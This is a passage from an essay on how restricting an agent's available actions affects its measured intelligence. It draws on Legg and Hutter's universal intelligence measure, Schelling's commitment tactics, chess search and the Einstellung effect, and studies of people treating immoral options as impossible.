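- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
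- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted values for every environment a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

They chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average. The measure is a definition rather than a usable test, because no program can compute K in general.

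### The best of a smaller set

Suppose the agent can no longer choose "up". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the optimal value of an environment as the highest value that any policy can reach in it. An unrestricted agent can follow any policy the restricted one can, by never choosing "up". Removing the action therefore cannot raise the optimal value of any environment. The same argument applies to the highest achievable Υ.

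How far the best score falls depends on which environments the agent needed the action in. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a performance between 0 and 1. Suppose the list contains three environments with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and that the full agent earns the maximum of 1 in each. Without the action, the agent earns 0 in any environment where the action is indispensable.

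| Where the lost action is indispensable | Sum | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Only in the three-bit environment | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 | 0.75 |
| Only in the two-bit environment | 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Only in the one-bit environment | 0 + 0.25 + 0.125 | 0.375 |

Losing one action can thus lower the agent's score by one seventh or by four sevenths, although the agent fails in only one environment in each case.

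The differences are far larger with realistic environments. Even if the shortest program for chess were only 100 bits long, which is surely too short, chess would have a weight of less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. Legg and Hutter use this to explain why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence even though it plays chess well. For the same reason, an otherwise capable agent's universal intelligence would barely fall if it lost the ability to play chess or to do any other single complicated activity, such as surgery. It would fall much more if the agent could not press the one button that gives a reward in some trivial environment.

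*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weights used here. If the three environments in the table had equal weights, an agent that failed in any one of them would lose a third of the score.

The subset argument is about the best an agent could do, and a particular agent may do much worse. In the Two Coins Game, an agent that guesses at random wins a third of the time. If it can no longer guess 0, it wins three eighths of the time, because it more often guesses one head, the most likely result. The formula also leaves out the time an agent spends examining its options, which matters a great deal to chess players.

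Even a sensible agent can gain from a restriction. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player who was unable to say "Yes" a thirteenth time would survive. The best policy was to say "No" only to the thirteenth note, which any player could have done but had no reason to do. Legg and Hutter say "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. They want a measure that rewards such reasoning on average, even if it sometimes ends badly.

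### Unable to act or unwilling

Another of their environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve each turn. Climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3 in total, and always resting earns 1/16.

Agents might always rest for different reasons. One cannot climb. Another considers only the next reward, so it sees no point in climbing. A third can climb and knows that doing so would bring more reward, but refuses. All three earn 1/16. If they also made the same choices in every other environment, they would have the same Υ, because they would be the same policy π. A policy specifies which action follows each history, but not what else the agent could have done or whether it considered doing it.

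Legg and Hutter accept this, calling their approach "unabashedly functional". They would give a high score to an impossibly large table of stored answers if it performed well enough. More awkwardly, if the locked-in patient whom Bengio and colleagues describe could send no signal at all, she would get the same score as a machine that does nothing. Legg and Hutter answer that hidden intelligence has no practical consequence, but that answer fits an engineer's choice between machines better than it fits the patient's case.

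Applying the formula twice, once with the barrier and once without it, can partly distinguish an agent that can't reach the slide from one that refuses to climb. If the first agent is given a ladder, its score should rise, while the second agent's score will stay the same. The scores still don't distinguish refusing to climb from never having thought of it. To do that, one would need to give the agent a hint or look inside it.

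### Actions that would never have been best

Removing an action does not reduce an agent's performance in an environment where that action would never have been the best one. With two fair coins, an agent that cannot guess "one head" can win at most a quarter of the time instead of half. But if each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result, and an agent that knows this does just as well without the option of guessing one.

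"Best" here means best by the reward used. If the woman on the step is rewarded only for getting indoors quickly, refusing to break the glass lowers her score. If the reward also counts the price of the pane, and gives it more weight than two hours of her time, refusing does not lower her score. Similarly, stopping an AI system from doing something harmful lowers its best achievable score only in environments whose rewards favour the harm.

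However, every action is useful in some environment. Legg and Hutter's sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including one that gives reward only for sending an email. A system that cannot send email scores 0 there. A developer can therefore say that a restriction does not lower the system's score on a particular range of tasks, but cannot say this of every environment.

### When other agents can see the restriction

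The subset argument assumes that the environment stays the same when the agent loses an action. This assumption can fail if the environment contains other agents who know about the loss. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes tactics that depend on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this, and would rather take $16,000 than not sell, has to accept that price.

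Schelling also mentions two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Game theorists call a situation like this chicken. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first and Bob's second.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Bob swerves with probability p, Ann's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if she swerves and 4p if she goes straight. These are equal when p is 2/3. If both drivers swerve with probability 2/3, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Each gets 8/3 (about 2.67) on average, and they crash one time in nine.

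Now suppose Ann's steering locks and Bob can see that it has. He can swerve and get 2 or crash and get 0, so he swerves. Ann gets 4, about 1.33 more than before she lost the option.

Ann's gain depends on what would have happened if her steering had worked. The game also has an equilibrium in which she goes straight and Bob swerves, which would have given her the same 4. Her gain also depends on Bob noticing that her steering has locked. If he doesn't, and still swerves two times in three, she averages 2.67 as before. If his steering has locked too, they both get 0. Schelling (1980) describes the same danger in bargaining by letter, where each side may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. He compares commitment to having the first move, because it works by changing what the other player expects, and warns that a failed commitment leaves a player worse off than necessary.

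In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment responds only to the history of actions and perceptions. Bob responds to the fact that Ann cannot swerve, so Ann faces a different environment μ when her steering is locked. If she could lock the steering herself in full view of Bob, locking it would be one more action in a larger game, and the subset argument would apply to that game. The exception is a restriction that the agent did not choose, as in Schelling's example of a buyer's representative whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

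The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits Schelling with showing that a party can gain by "overtly worsening its own options". But locking her steering does not make Ann cleverer. Schelling notes that intelligence is not always an advantage in bargaining, since a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A higher reward in such a game is therefore poor evidence of higher intelligence.

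People sometimes use commitment to constrain their own later selves. Schelling mentions a smoker who goes on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. He could have packed them and not smoked them, so leaving them behind does not improve on the best policy open to him. It helps because he does not expect to follow that policy.

### The choice of reference machine

The complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits in the toy example were assumed. Real complexities depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in this field therefore treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine,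 one that can imitate all the others.

This works well for prediction, where a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, but less well for Υ, where a two-bit difference in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of four. If another machine swapped the complexities of the one-bit and three-bit environments, losing an action that had lowered the score by four sevenths would lower it by only one seventh. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

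Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and the only other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. They give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and share the rest among all the others. These are still legitimate weights. Any agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the action that leads to heaven, and below 0.001 if it starts with the other.

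An agent that has lost the heavenly action then scores below 0.001, however well it reasons. An agent that has lost the hellish action scores above 0.999, even though it can do only one thing, which leaves little room for intelligence. Swapping heaven and hell would also swap the two agents' scores.

Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which every policy gets the same score, provided that only a fixed number of steps count. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Restricting its actions would therefore not lower its score. They regard this machine as unnatural, partly because it has no short programs and would have to be rebuilt if more steps counted.

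Leike and Hutter's other construction bears more closely on agents that have an action but never use it. AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible Υ, starts with a weight for every environment and updates the weights as it learns. Leike and Hutter give half the starting weight to an environment that behaves like an ordinary one while the agent follows a set policy, but sends the agent to hell as soon as it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. Experience can't correct this, because an agent that follows the policy sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin.

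This AIXI agent has all its actions and can calculate perfectly, but it takes one scenario far too seriously. Its error is the opposite of that of the woman who never thinks of the pan on her stove. The agent can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine, while a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum on a machine with the matching bias.

The subset argument still holds given these results, because the best unrestricted agent scores at least as high as the best restricted one on every reference machine. But the gap between them can be anything from zero to almost the whole scale, so the figures of 0.75 and 0.375 are significant only for the stipulated weights. When the comparison is between two particular agents rather than the best of each kind, changing the machine can reverse their order.

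A natural choice of machine would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but object that one would then have to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any class of machines with desirable properties for induction must exclude arbitrary weightings, which narrows the choice but does not identify a single machine.

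Other papers settle the choice of reference machine by agreement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes a fixed machine, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the specific choice matters little once everyone accepts the same minimal machine. That argument concerns prediction, where the choice was already least troublesome. For agents that act, a shared machine would let two laboratories agree on how much a restriction had lowered an agent's score, but the size of the drop would still partly depend on the machine they had picked.

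## Chess players and programs that examine few moves

An agent in Legg and Hutter's formula has no time limit for choosing an action, but a chess player usually does. Removing an action cannot raise the best score an agent could achieve, yet a player with limited time may do better by never considering most of the legal moves. Chess suits this question because its rules define exactly which actions are available.

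### Shannon's two kinds of program

In principle, a machine could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained why this is impractical in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), one of the first papers on computer chess. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible lines of play. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

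Shannon imagines two players of unlimited intellect who look at the pieces for a moment, after which either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Players with limited intellect have to stop calculating at some point and judge the position reached. He suggests a rough score that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, adjusted for features such as weak pawns. The machine then assumes that it will always pick the move leading to the highest score and that its opponent will pick the move leading to the lowest.

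Claude Shannon used the term *type A* for a program that examines every legal move, every reply and so on, to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at a million a second. Because the program stops at the same depth everywhere, it may stop just after White captures a queen and count White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture.

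A *type B* program follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position settles. It also gives each move a quick preliminary score to decide whether to explore it. The score required rises with depth, so the program might consider all its own first moves but only the more forceful replies.

A program that examines fewer moves in each position can look further ahead. If it can evaluate N positions and examines b moves in each, it can look d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), where b<sup>d</sup> = N and so d = log N / log b. For a program that can evaluate one million positions, examining all 30 moves gives a depth of about 4.1 half-moves, and examining five selected moves gives about 8.6.

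The extra depth helps only if the five moves are the right ones. Suppose the best move is among them 95 per cent of the time, independently at each turn. The program then has a 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66 per cent, chance of keeping the entire best line for eight half-moves. If the selection is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 92 per cent. Shannon warned against screening out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can capture it. These moves are often very strong because the capture is unsafe.

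How well early programs played depended heavily on the rule they used to select moves. According to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, Alan Turing's 1951 program explored only lines involving captures. Turing worked out its moves by hand. It played aimlessly and lost to a weak player. A later type B program on an IBM 704 computer looked four half-moves ahead in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur.

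### Moves a program can safely skip

A program can skip some moves without risk. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to evaluate. If Black always chooses the best reply, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6.

Suppose a program playing White is choosing among three moves, each with three possible replies. It examines every reply to the first move and finds that the move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move leads to −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black would prefer one of them only if it were even worse for White. If the first reply it tries to the third move leads to −6, it can skip the other two there as well. It has then evaluated five positions instead of nine, and it is certain to choose the same move as if it had evaluated them all.

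This method is *alpha-beta pruning*, and it saves more work as the search gets deeper. If a program always tried the best move first, it could look seven half-moves ahead by evaluating 30<sup>4</sup> + 30<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 836,999 positions, instead of almost 22 billion without pruning. In this ideal case, a program limited to a million positions could search seven half-moves ahead instead of four without missing anything. Real programs can't order the moves perfectly, but they get closer by using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one.

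Shannon did not foresee that brute-force search would become very successful from the 1970s onwards, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* credits to alpha-beta and its refinements. Type B programs had been more popular until then, but they sometimes missed serious tactics because their selection rules had discarded the crucial move.

Programmers then added riskier shortcuts to alpha-beta. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several used by Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship. In *null-move pruning*, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be so good that the opponent would never have allowed it, the program searches no further, on the assumption that some real move must be better than passing.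 That assumption fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move worsens the player's position, so Stockfish uses simple rules to estimate when zugzwang is likely. In *late move reductions*, it searches moves that look unpromising less deeply.

These shortcuts can discard the best move, which alpha-beta never does. Programmers accept this because a program usually finds more good moves in the time saved than it loses to the shortcuts. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most modern programs as closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity.

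### Fewer positions, chosen better

Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched roughly 100 to 200 million positions a second. Two decades later, DeepMind's program AlphaZero played much stronger chess while searching far fewer positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compared it with Stockfish in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

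| Program | Chess positions searched per second |
| --- | --- |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | roughly 100 to 200 million |
| Stockfish, 2016 champion version | about 60 million |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | about 60,000 |

AlphaZero played Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when Stockfish had 30 times as much thinking time.

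AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. To choose a move, AlphaZero plays out many lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. It can consider any legal move, but it spends almost no time on most of them. Silver and colleagues call this arguably a more human way of searching, and trace the idea to Shannon.

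However, the number of positions AlphaZero examined understates how much computation it used. Running a large neural network on one position takes far more computation than applying Stockfish's formula, and AlphaZero had four specialised chips in addition to the 44 processor cores that each program used. AlphaZero also needed extensive training to become so selective. In the 2017 version of the experiment, it learned chess from 44 million games against itself, which the researchers generated on 5,000 specialised chips. What it learned was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

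Wide search remained useful after this result. In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that alpha-beta programs built on neural networks had not yet been able to compete with those that used faster, handmade formulas. *ChessQA* (2025) cites a 2020 announcement by Stockfish's developers that they were adding a neural network to judge positions. The network is small enough to run very quickly, so Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search. Leading engines now combine a learned evaluation of positions with a search that is still enormous by human standards.

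### How many moves strong players examine

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess positions to masters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In one of these experiments, which Shannon describes, the master examined 44 positions across 16 variations, the longest of which was nine half-moves deep. Examining every possibility to a depth of just two half-moves would have meant looking at about 900 positions.

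Later figures are rougher but similar in scale. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. *AlphaZero*, a summary for general readers by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), gives hundreds for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for a conventional engine.

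Strong players can look far ahead in a few lines of play. Shannon credits world champions with combinations 15 or 20 moves deep. But he also quotes the American master Reuben Fine, who called the idea that masters foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy". Fine advised noting the main consequences for two moves and working out forced lines as they arise.

Masters can manage with so little calculation because they recognise many patterns. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes the theory that players store thousands of *chunks*, or familiar groups of pieces, and that recognising one brings to mind the plans and moves that usually go with it. Chunks also let stronger players look further ahead, because they can think in larger units than single moves.

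Chess players start narrowing their options almost as soon as they see the board. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of experts and intermediate players as they looked for White's best move. Within their first five fixations (the brief pauses between eye movements), before anyone could have calculated much, the experts were looking more often than the intermediates at the pieces relevant to that move.

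### The best program for the hardware

Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology and early chess programs, argued that a theory of rational choice must account for limits on the chooser's time, information and computing power. He called this *bounded rationality*. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) cite Simon in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* and write that people in complicated situations usually look for a solution that is good enough, because they may not be able to find the best one.

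"Good enough" is a loose standard, though, and could excuse almost any omission. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a stricter one. They compare an agent's program with all the other programs that its hardware could run. The *bounded-optimal* program is the l that maximizes V(l, M, E), the expected value of running program l on machine M in environment E. They suggest defining artificial intelligence as the study of such programs, but admit that this definition might not last.

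Suppose a machine can evaluate a million positions per move, and the program that would win the most games on it examines only five of the 30 moves available in each position. A program that examined all 30 would win fewer games, so leaving 25 unexamined is not a flaw. But a program that examines five moves does fall short of what the machine could do if its rule for choosing them keeps missing good moves and another rule would be just as fast and miss fewer.

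Bounded optimality is also judged by results over a whole range of situations. A bounded-optimal program can therefore blunder in a particular position if the habit that caused the blunder wins more than it loses elsewhere, so a single mistake does not show that an agent selects its options badly.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Psychologists call it the *Einstellung* effect when an idea that comes easily to mind keeps someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about water jugs. Pertti Saariluoma later found it in chess players, but his players were relatively weak, and he did not check whether those who missed the better solution could have found it.

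Bilalić and colleagues tested 34 strong players on a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which White gives up the queen so that one of Black's own pieces blocks the king's escape. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win, set no time limit and recorded them thinking aloud.

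Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a second position. It was the same except that a black bishop stood on a different square, which prevented the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Another 24 players of average to good club strength saw only this second position.

In the results below, strength is in standard deviations above the average rated player. One standard deviation is 200 points on the Elo chess rating scale.

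| Players | Strength | Found the short mate with the smothered mate possible | Found it with the smothered mate blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

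All the strong players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. When that mate was available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Ordinarily, a player that much weaker than an opponent has almost no chance of winning.

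The first experiment is weak support for this figure on its own. The groups were small (13 per cent of class B is one player), and although no candidate master or class C player succeeded, that doesn't mean the two groups were equally good. The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave 36 other strong players four more problems and asked for the best move in each, allowing five minutes per problem. Grandmasters and international masters together found 92 per cent of the best moves, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. With the familiar move disabled, class A players found 91 per cent, class B 66 per cent and class C 47 per cent.

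The comparison is also uneven because the weaker players had an easier task. When the researchers tried the original two-mate position on some players below candidate master, all of them failed. The results don't suggest that the experts would have done better if they had known less chess.

To find out what the experts were doing, the same researchers tracked the eyes of two new groups of candidate masters in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise in their 2010 review. Everyone who saw only the position with the smothered mate blocked found the three-move win, but nobody who saw the position with both mates did. Those players said they were searching for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the three-move win.

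Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a similar pattern when the better move was in a different part of the board. Players who chose the familiar move kept looking at it throughout, while the experts who found the better one gradually looked away. In another version, where the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

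### Whether the players were less intelligent

The players were still able to find the three-move mate. The simplest evidence is that moving one bishop restored their performance, which the smothered mate had lowered. Nor were they simply following habit, since experts drop a familiar move when they see that it is bad. The trouble arises mainly when the first idea is good but another is better.

Stopping early is often reasonable in that case, since a five-move checkmate wins the game as surely as a three-move one. The candidate masters who missed the shorter mate had looked for it for a median of eight seconds, but once the smothered mate was impossible, they took two minutes on average to find the shorter one. Part of that delay was a lingering effect of the first position, but a comparable group who had never seen that position still took 37 seconds on average. So some of the failures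 may have come from stopping too soon, as well as from looking in the wrong place. Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the successful players were more persistent, because those players searched no longer than the others. But grandmasters may need only seven seconds for a search that would take a candidate master much longer.

Missing the better move mattered more in the second experiment. In one of its problems, the better move sacrifices the queen and forces checkmate, while the familiar move wins only a little material. A candidate master who settled for the familiar move gave up a forced checkmate.

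Players can also wrongly reject an option they have considered. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening saw three related positions. A standard pawn advance was right in the first and wrong in the second, where a bishop stood on a different square. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance right again. Four of the five grandmasters chose it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players had mentioned the advance but dismissed it. Those who then chose another move had ruled it out for a reason that no longer applied.

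The players' mistake is therefore better described as a useful kind of selectivity misfiring than as a loss of intelligence. The same pull towards familiar patterns lets a master choose a sensible move after examining 44 positions. A player without it would have to work out every position from scratch and would run out of time. The grandmasters' results also count against the view that expertise makes people rigid, since the most expert players were the least affected. Because they knew more patterns, they avoided the trap without having to consider every move, and sometimes saw the better move immediately.

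This does not excuse the failures entirely, because grandmasters show that better selection is possible with roughly the same brain. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, the candidate masters fell short. Chess players also seem to know little about this weakness. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. These experts guessed 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the true figures were 18 per cent and zero. A player who knew about the effect could at least try asking what she would do if the smothered mate were impossible, as it was when the researchers moved the bishop.

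## People who do not think of options they have

In experiments on decisions, the experimenter usually supplies the options, as buttons to press or objects to choose from, but in ordinary life people have to come up with their own. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, illustrate this with someone who has just missed a train. Unlike a chess player, who can always work out a complete list of her available actions, she might read, phone a friend or look for a bus, but only if these things occur to her.

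Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of an action that someone treats as a candidate for choice. Such an option may be unavailable, as when a tourist considers going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. Far more often, an available action goes unconsidered. The traveller on the platform could stand on her head, buy seven cans of tomatoes or buy eight, but people do not come up with options by listing everything they could do. The options that occur to them usually seem at least somewhat worth doing.

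People don't mind failing to think of useless options. But they also fail to think of actions that would work but would be wrong, and of actions that would have been their best choice. The same mental process could explain why someone who needs a ride doesn't think of stealing a car, which looks like decency, and why someone locked out of the house doesn't think of the unlatched kitchen window, which looks like a lapse.

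### Wrong actions that seem impossible

In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, the psychologists Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied how people judge which actions are possible before they have time to think. Participants read short stories about people with a problem. In one, Josh is on his way to catch a flight when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants then judged whether events were possible. The study used 144 events of five kinds, which Phillips (2017) illustrates with Josh's story.

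| Kind of event | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Josh hails a taxi |
| Improbable | He fixes the car by banging on it |
| Physically impossible | He teleports to the airport |
| Immoral | He sneaks onto public transport |
| Irrational | He sells his car for a ride to the airport |

Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had as long as they wanted. The time limit made no real difference to judgments about the ordinary actions, which both groups called possible. But hurried participants were much more likely to say that the immoral actions were impossible, and somewhat more likely to say the same of the irrational ones.

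The summaries written for the public disagree about the size of the effect. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) reports that hurried participants called immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, and that participants who reflected rarely did so. *The impossibility of immorality* (Medical Xpress, 2017), a Harvard press release, reports that hurried participants called as many as half of the immoral actions impossible, compared with a quarter for those who reflected. The figures for hurried participants may be compatible, since Phillips's includes irrational actions, for which the effect was weaker. A quarter is harder to reconcile with "rarely". If the press release is right, extra time roughly halved the effect but did not remove it.

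The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked what somebody "could," "might" or "may" do, rather than what was "possible." They then studied judgments about whether circumstances had forced someone to act as he did, which depend on what else he could have done. Suppose Josh could catch his flight only by stealing a car, and so he misses it. Anyone who doesn't treat theft as a real possibility will say that he had no choice. Phillips and Cushman found that these judgments followed the hurried answers about what was possible rather than the reflective ones.

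In *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips report four further studies on freedom, which found that people thought an agent had acted more freely when the alternatives to the action seemed more normal. This would help explain why people are more inclined to say someone acted freely once they learn he did something wrong. A car thief, for example, could have done something perfectly normal instead, such as calling a taxi.

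These findings apply to the people who judge an agent as much as to the agent, because they too are liable to overlook some of its options. A neighbour watching the woman on the step might agree that she has no choice but to wait, even though she could break the glass.

### Whether the participants failed to think of the wrong actions

The experiments don't directly show that wrong actions fail to come to mind. The participants had just read the action on a screen, so it was already in their minds when they called it impossible. With only 1.5 seconds to answer, they may also have taken "possible" to mean "permissible", much as a parent who tells a child "You can't hit your sister" means that the child isn't allowed to.

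*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later study from Phillips's laboratory, used 240 actions in 12 stories. In one, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead (ordinary), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral) or postpone the party for a month (irrational). The researchers asked each of 584 people one of five moral questions about the actions, such as whether each action was morally acceptable or whether Emily should do it.

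For each question, they calculated the share of people who said yes to each action, then correlated these shares for every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 means that the shares rose and fell exactly together. For the immoral actions, the average correlation was 0.23 when people took their time and 0.83 when they answered quickly. So people distinguish between what is acceptable and what one should do when they reflect, but give much the same answer to both when they are in a hurry.

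People in a hurry were also more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not permissible. One of the improbable events in Emily's story is that she finds a nut-free cake in the house, which wouldn't be wrong. So haste makes people more likely both to call wrong actions impossible and to call impossible actions wrong. They may be making one quick judgment about which actions are worth considering, and using it to answer whatever question the experimenter asks. That is a simpler explanation than a separate sense of possibility restricted by morality, though it still implies that people are less inclined to consider wrong actions from the start.

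Young children make this mistake even when they aren't rushed. In earlier experiments that the same paper reviews, children aged three to five said that immoral actions such as stealing were impossible and would require magic. They said this about as often as they did for violations of physical law.

### The war prediction and the problem of other people's wrongdoing

In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment as a registered report, which a journal reviews before data collection. They again found that people intuitively treat immoral actions as impossible and change their minds when they deliberate. The effect also varied with how bad the action was. For example, it differed between killing a person and torturing a child.

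Watkins and Brandt also predicted that if people's quick sense of what is possible depends on the rules of the situation, it should change when the same acts are set in a war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible but killing non-combatants is not. The war setting did not have the effect they expected. Perhaps the quick judgment relies on the rules of everyday life and adjusts poorly to unusual settings. Or people with no experience of war may need more than a second or two to apply its rules, in which case soldiers might answer differently.

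Cushman raised a different worry when he asked, "Isn't this a horrible blind spot?" Someone who assumed that other people could not do wrong would be very easy to cheat. Medical Xpress reports that he and Phillips suggest people switch between two ways of assessing possibilities, using one limited by morality for their own actions and those of people close to them, and another to anticipate harm from everyone else.

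The suggestion is plausible, but these experiments don't support that division. Participants treated immoral options as impossible for Josh and Emily, who were strangers to them. People clearly need to be able to leave an act out of their own options while keeping it among the scenarios they can imagine. The woman on the step need never think of burgling her neighbour, but if she comes home to find her door open and the television gone, she ought to be able to think of a burglar.

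### Why likely and valuable actions come to mind

*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research across the cognitive sciences and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. It proposes that this bias plausibly exists mainly to help people make decisions. On this account, most of the bad actions that are physically possible never occur to people, rather than being considered and rejected.

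Not thinking of an option can be worth the occasional mistake. Suppose an unusual solution is the best one in one problem out of 500, and saves an hour when it is. Considering it every time then saves an average of 1/500 of an hour, or 7.2 seconds, per problem. If considering it takes ten seconds, a person who never thinks of it spends less time overall, though she wastes an hour on one problem in 500.

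The answer changes if the rare case matters more. If the unusual solution saved ten hours, considering it would save an average of 72 seconds per problem, well over the ten seconds it takes. This is one reason why forgetting a pan on a lit stove seems worse than forgetting a window. Checking the stove is a habit worth having even though the stove is nearly always off.

In this account, an action comes to mind because it is generally valuable, but it may not be valuable now. A mind that works this way will keep leaving out actions that are usually bad, even when circumstances have made them acceptable. The failed prediction about war fits this account, but it is weak evidence because it has other possible explanations.

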